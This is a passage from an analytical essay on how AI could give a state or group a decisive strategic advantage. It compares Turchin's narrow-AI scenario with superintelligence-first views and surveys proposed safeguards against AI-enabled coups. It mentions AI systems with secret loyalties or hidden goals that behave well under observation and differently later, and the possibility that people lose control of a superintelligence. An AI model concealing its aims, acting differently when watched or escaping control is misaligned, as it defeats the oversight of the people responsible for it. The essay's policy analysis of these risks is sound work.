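| Limits on very large training runs | Helps only if the state needs general models | Helps | Helps |
| Tests for hidden goals | Helps little | Helps find secret loyalties | Helps |
| Methods of making AI obedient | Helps little | May make things worse | Helps |

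As the last row shows, an AI that always follows its operators' instructions is safer if the main danger is that it will pursue its own goals, but more useful to a dictator. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI follow the law and refuse to help with coups. This would be a safer aim than complete obedience, though they admit that in a constitutional crisis an AI may not know which order is legal.

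Some of the same tests for hidden goals might expose both an AI secretly loyal to particular people and an AI with its own secret aims, because both would behave well under observation and differently later. These tests would help less against a state using narrow AI, because its tools might work exactly as its officials intended.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. They want AI companies to protect their models even from their own senior executives, and to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Sharing makes it harder for one group to get far ahead but gives more people access to dangerous tools, so it would suit planning and defensive software better than programs for designing weapons.

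Leaders could remove many of these safeguards if they became powerful enough. Davidson and colleagues still think the safeguards are worthwhile, partly because a leader may never consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity appears. The same reasoning applies to Turchin's state, whose leaders might be tempted to use a DSA they had not sought.

### Three doctrines and eight worlds

Experts disagree about more than whether AI will be narrow or general, and Amadori and colleagues describe three doctrines. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of a superintelligence to control it and gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Supporters of the extinction doctrine largely agree with them about how fast AI will develop and how powerful it will become, but think people will lose control of it. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work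 without letting one country dominate the others or ending civilisation.

Turchin doesn't fit any of these groups. Like proponents of the extinction doctrine, he fears that nobody can control a superintelligence, but he would respond by seeking dominance first with weaker AI. The survey defines the dominance doctrine by the arrival of superintelligence, so it has no obvious place for someone who expects a DSA without superintelligence.

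Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts don't fit neatly into one group. They use essays by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to illustrate both the dominance and replacement doctrines, and report that he puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Two of the survey's four contributors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. These are reasons not to treat the classification as a neutral measure of how many experts hold each view, though they don't make it wrong.

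In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds, each requiring a different American policy. The worlds differ in whether AI progresses to superintelligence or remains "bounded and jagged", meaning that it reaches limits and is much better at some tasks than others. They also differ in whether it is easy or hard for rivals to catch up, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or concentrating on using and copying what exists.

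Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might need an effort like the Manhattan Project if superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing. If the United States won, it would have to decide whether to stop other countries from following. With bounded AI, they expect a long competition in research and industry, with stakes that are high but lower than with superintelligence.

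Turchin's argument challenges that last assessment. AI could be bounded and jagged overall but exceptionally good at exposing secrets, and the stakes might then be just as high. Sullivan and Feldman's examples of jagged AI are strong at mathematics or coding and weak at judgement. A state with experienced officers could supply much of the missing judgement, so weaknesses that would stop an independent AI from taking over might not stop the state.

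Leads can also be short in superintelligence-first scenarios. Sullivan and Feldman describe a world where the United States reaches superintelligence first but others can quickly copy it. The United States would then have a brief chance to block its rivals or improve its own defences, much like Turchin's state with a one-year lead. According to UDLAP Observatorio Global's summary of their essay, Sullivan and Feldman advise planning for a most likely future but testing each policy against more dangerous ones.

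### Where the two camps really disagree

Supporters of both routes accept that AI could give someone a DSA, but they disagree about how much the AI itself has to do. In Turchin's scenario, a powerful state provides the weapons, judgement and organisation, so AI mainly has to expose rivals' secrets. Someone who expects only a superintelligence to succeed must think these resources won't be enough, probably because too many submarines and launchers will survive or because rivals will change their habits in time. Evidence about how reliably AI can track those weapons would help settle this more than another benchmark of general intelligence, but most of that evidence will remain secret.

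The two scenarios also differ in the gap they need between the arrival of decisive AI and superintelligence. If the gap is only a few months, whoever builds the superintelligence may overtake a state with decisive narrow AI before that state can act. A gap of several years gives the state more time, but this helps only if its rivals can't copy its tools or protect themselves first. Turchin's route works best if superintelligence is slow to arrive and the state's advantage is slow to spread. Developments since 2018 make both conditions look less likely for general models, but they are weak evidence about secret specialised tools.

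The deepest disagreement is over whether people can keep a superintelligence under control. If they can, Turchin's state would be risking a world war to prevent something that might have been safe. If they can't, the winner of a race to superintelligence would gain nothing, and a government that believed this might consider even a dangerous takeover with weaker AI. Two governments could agree about every country's military and computing power and still choose opposite policies because they disagreed about control.
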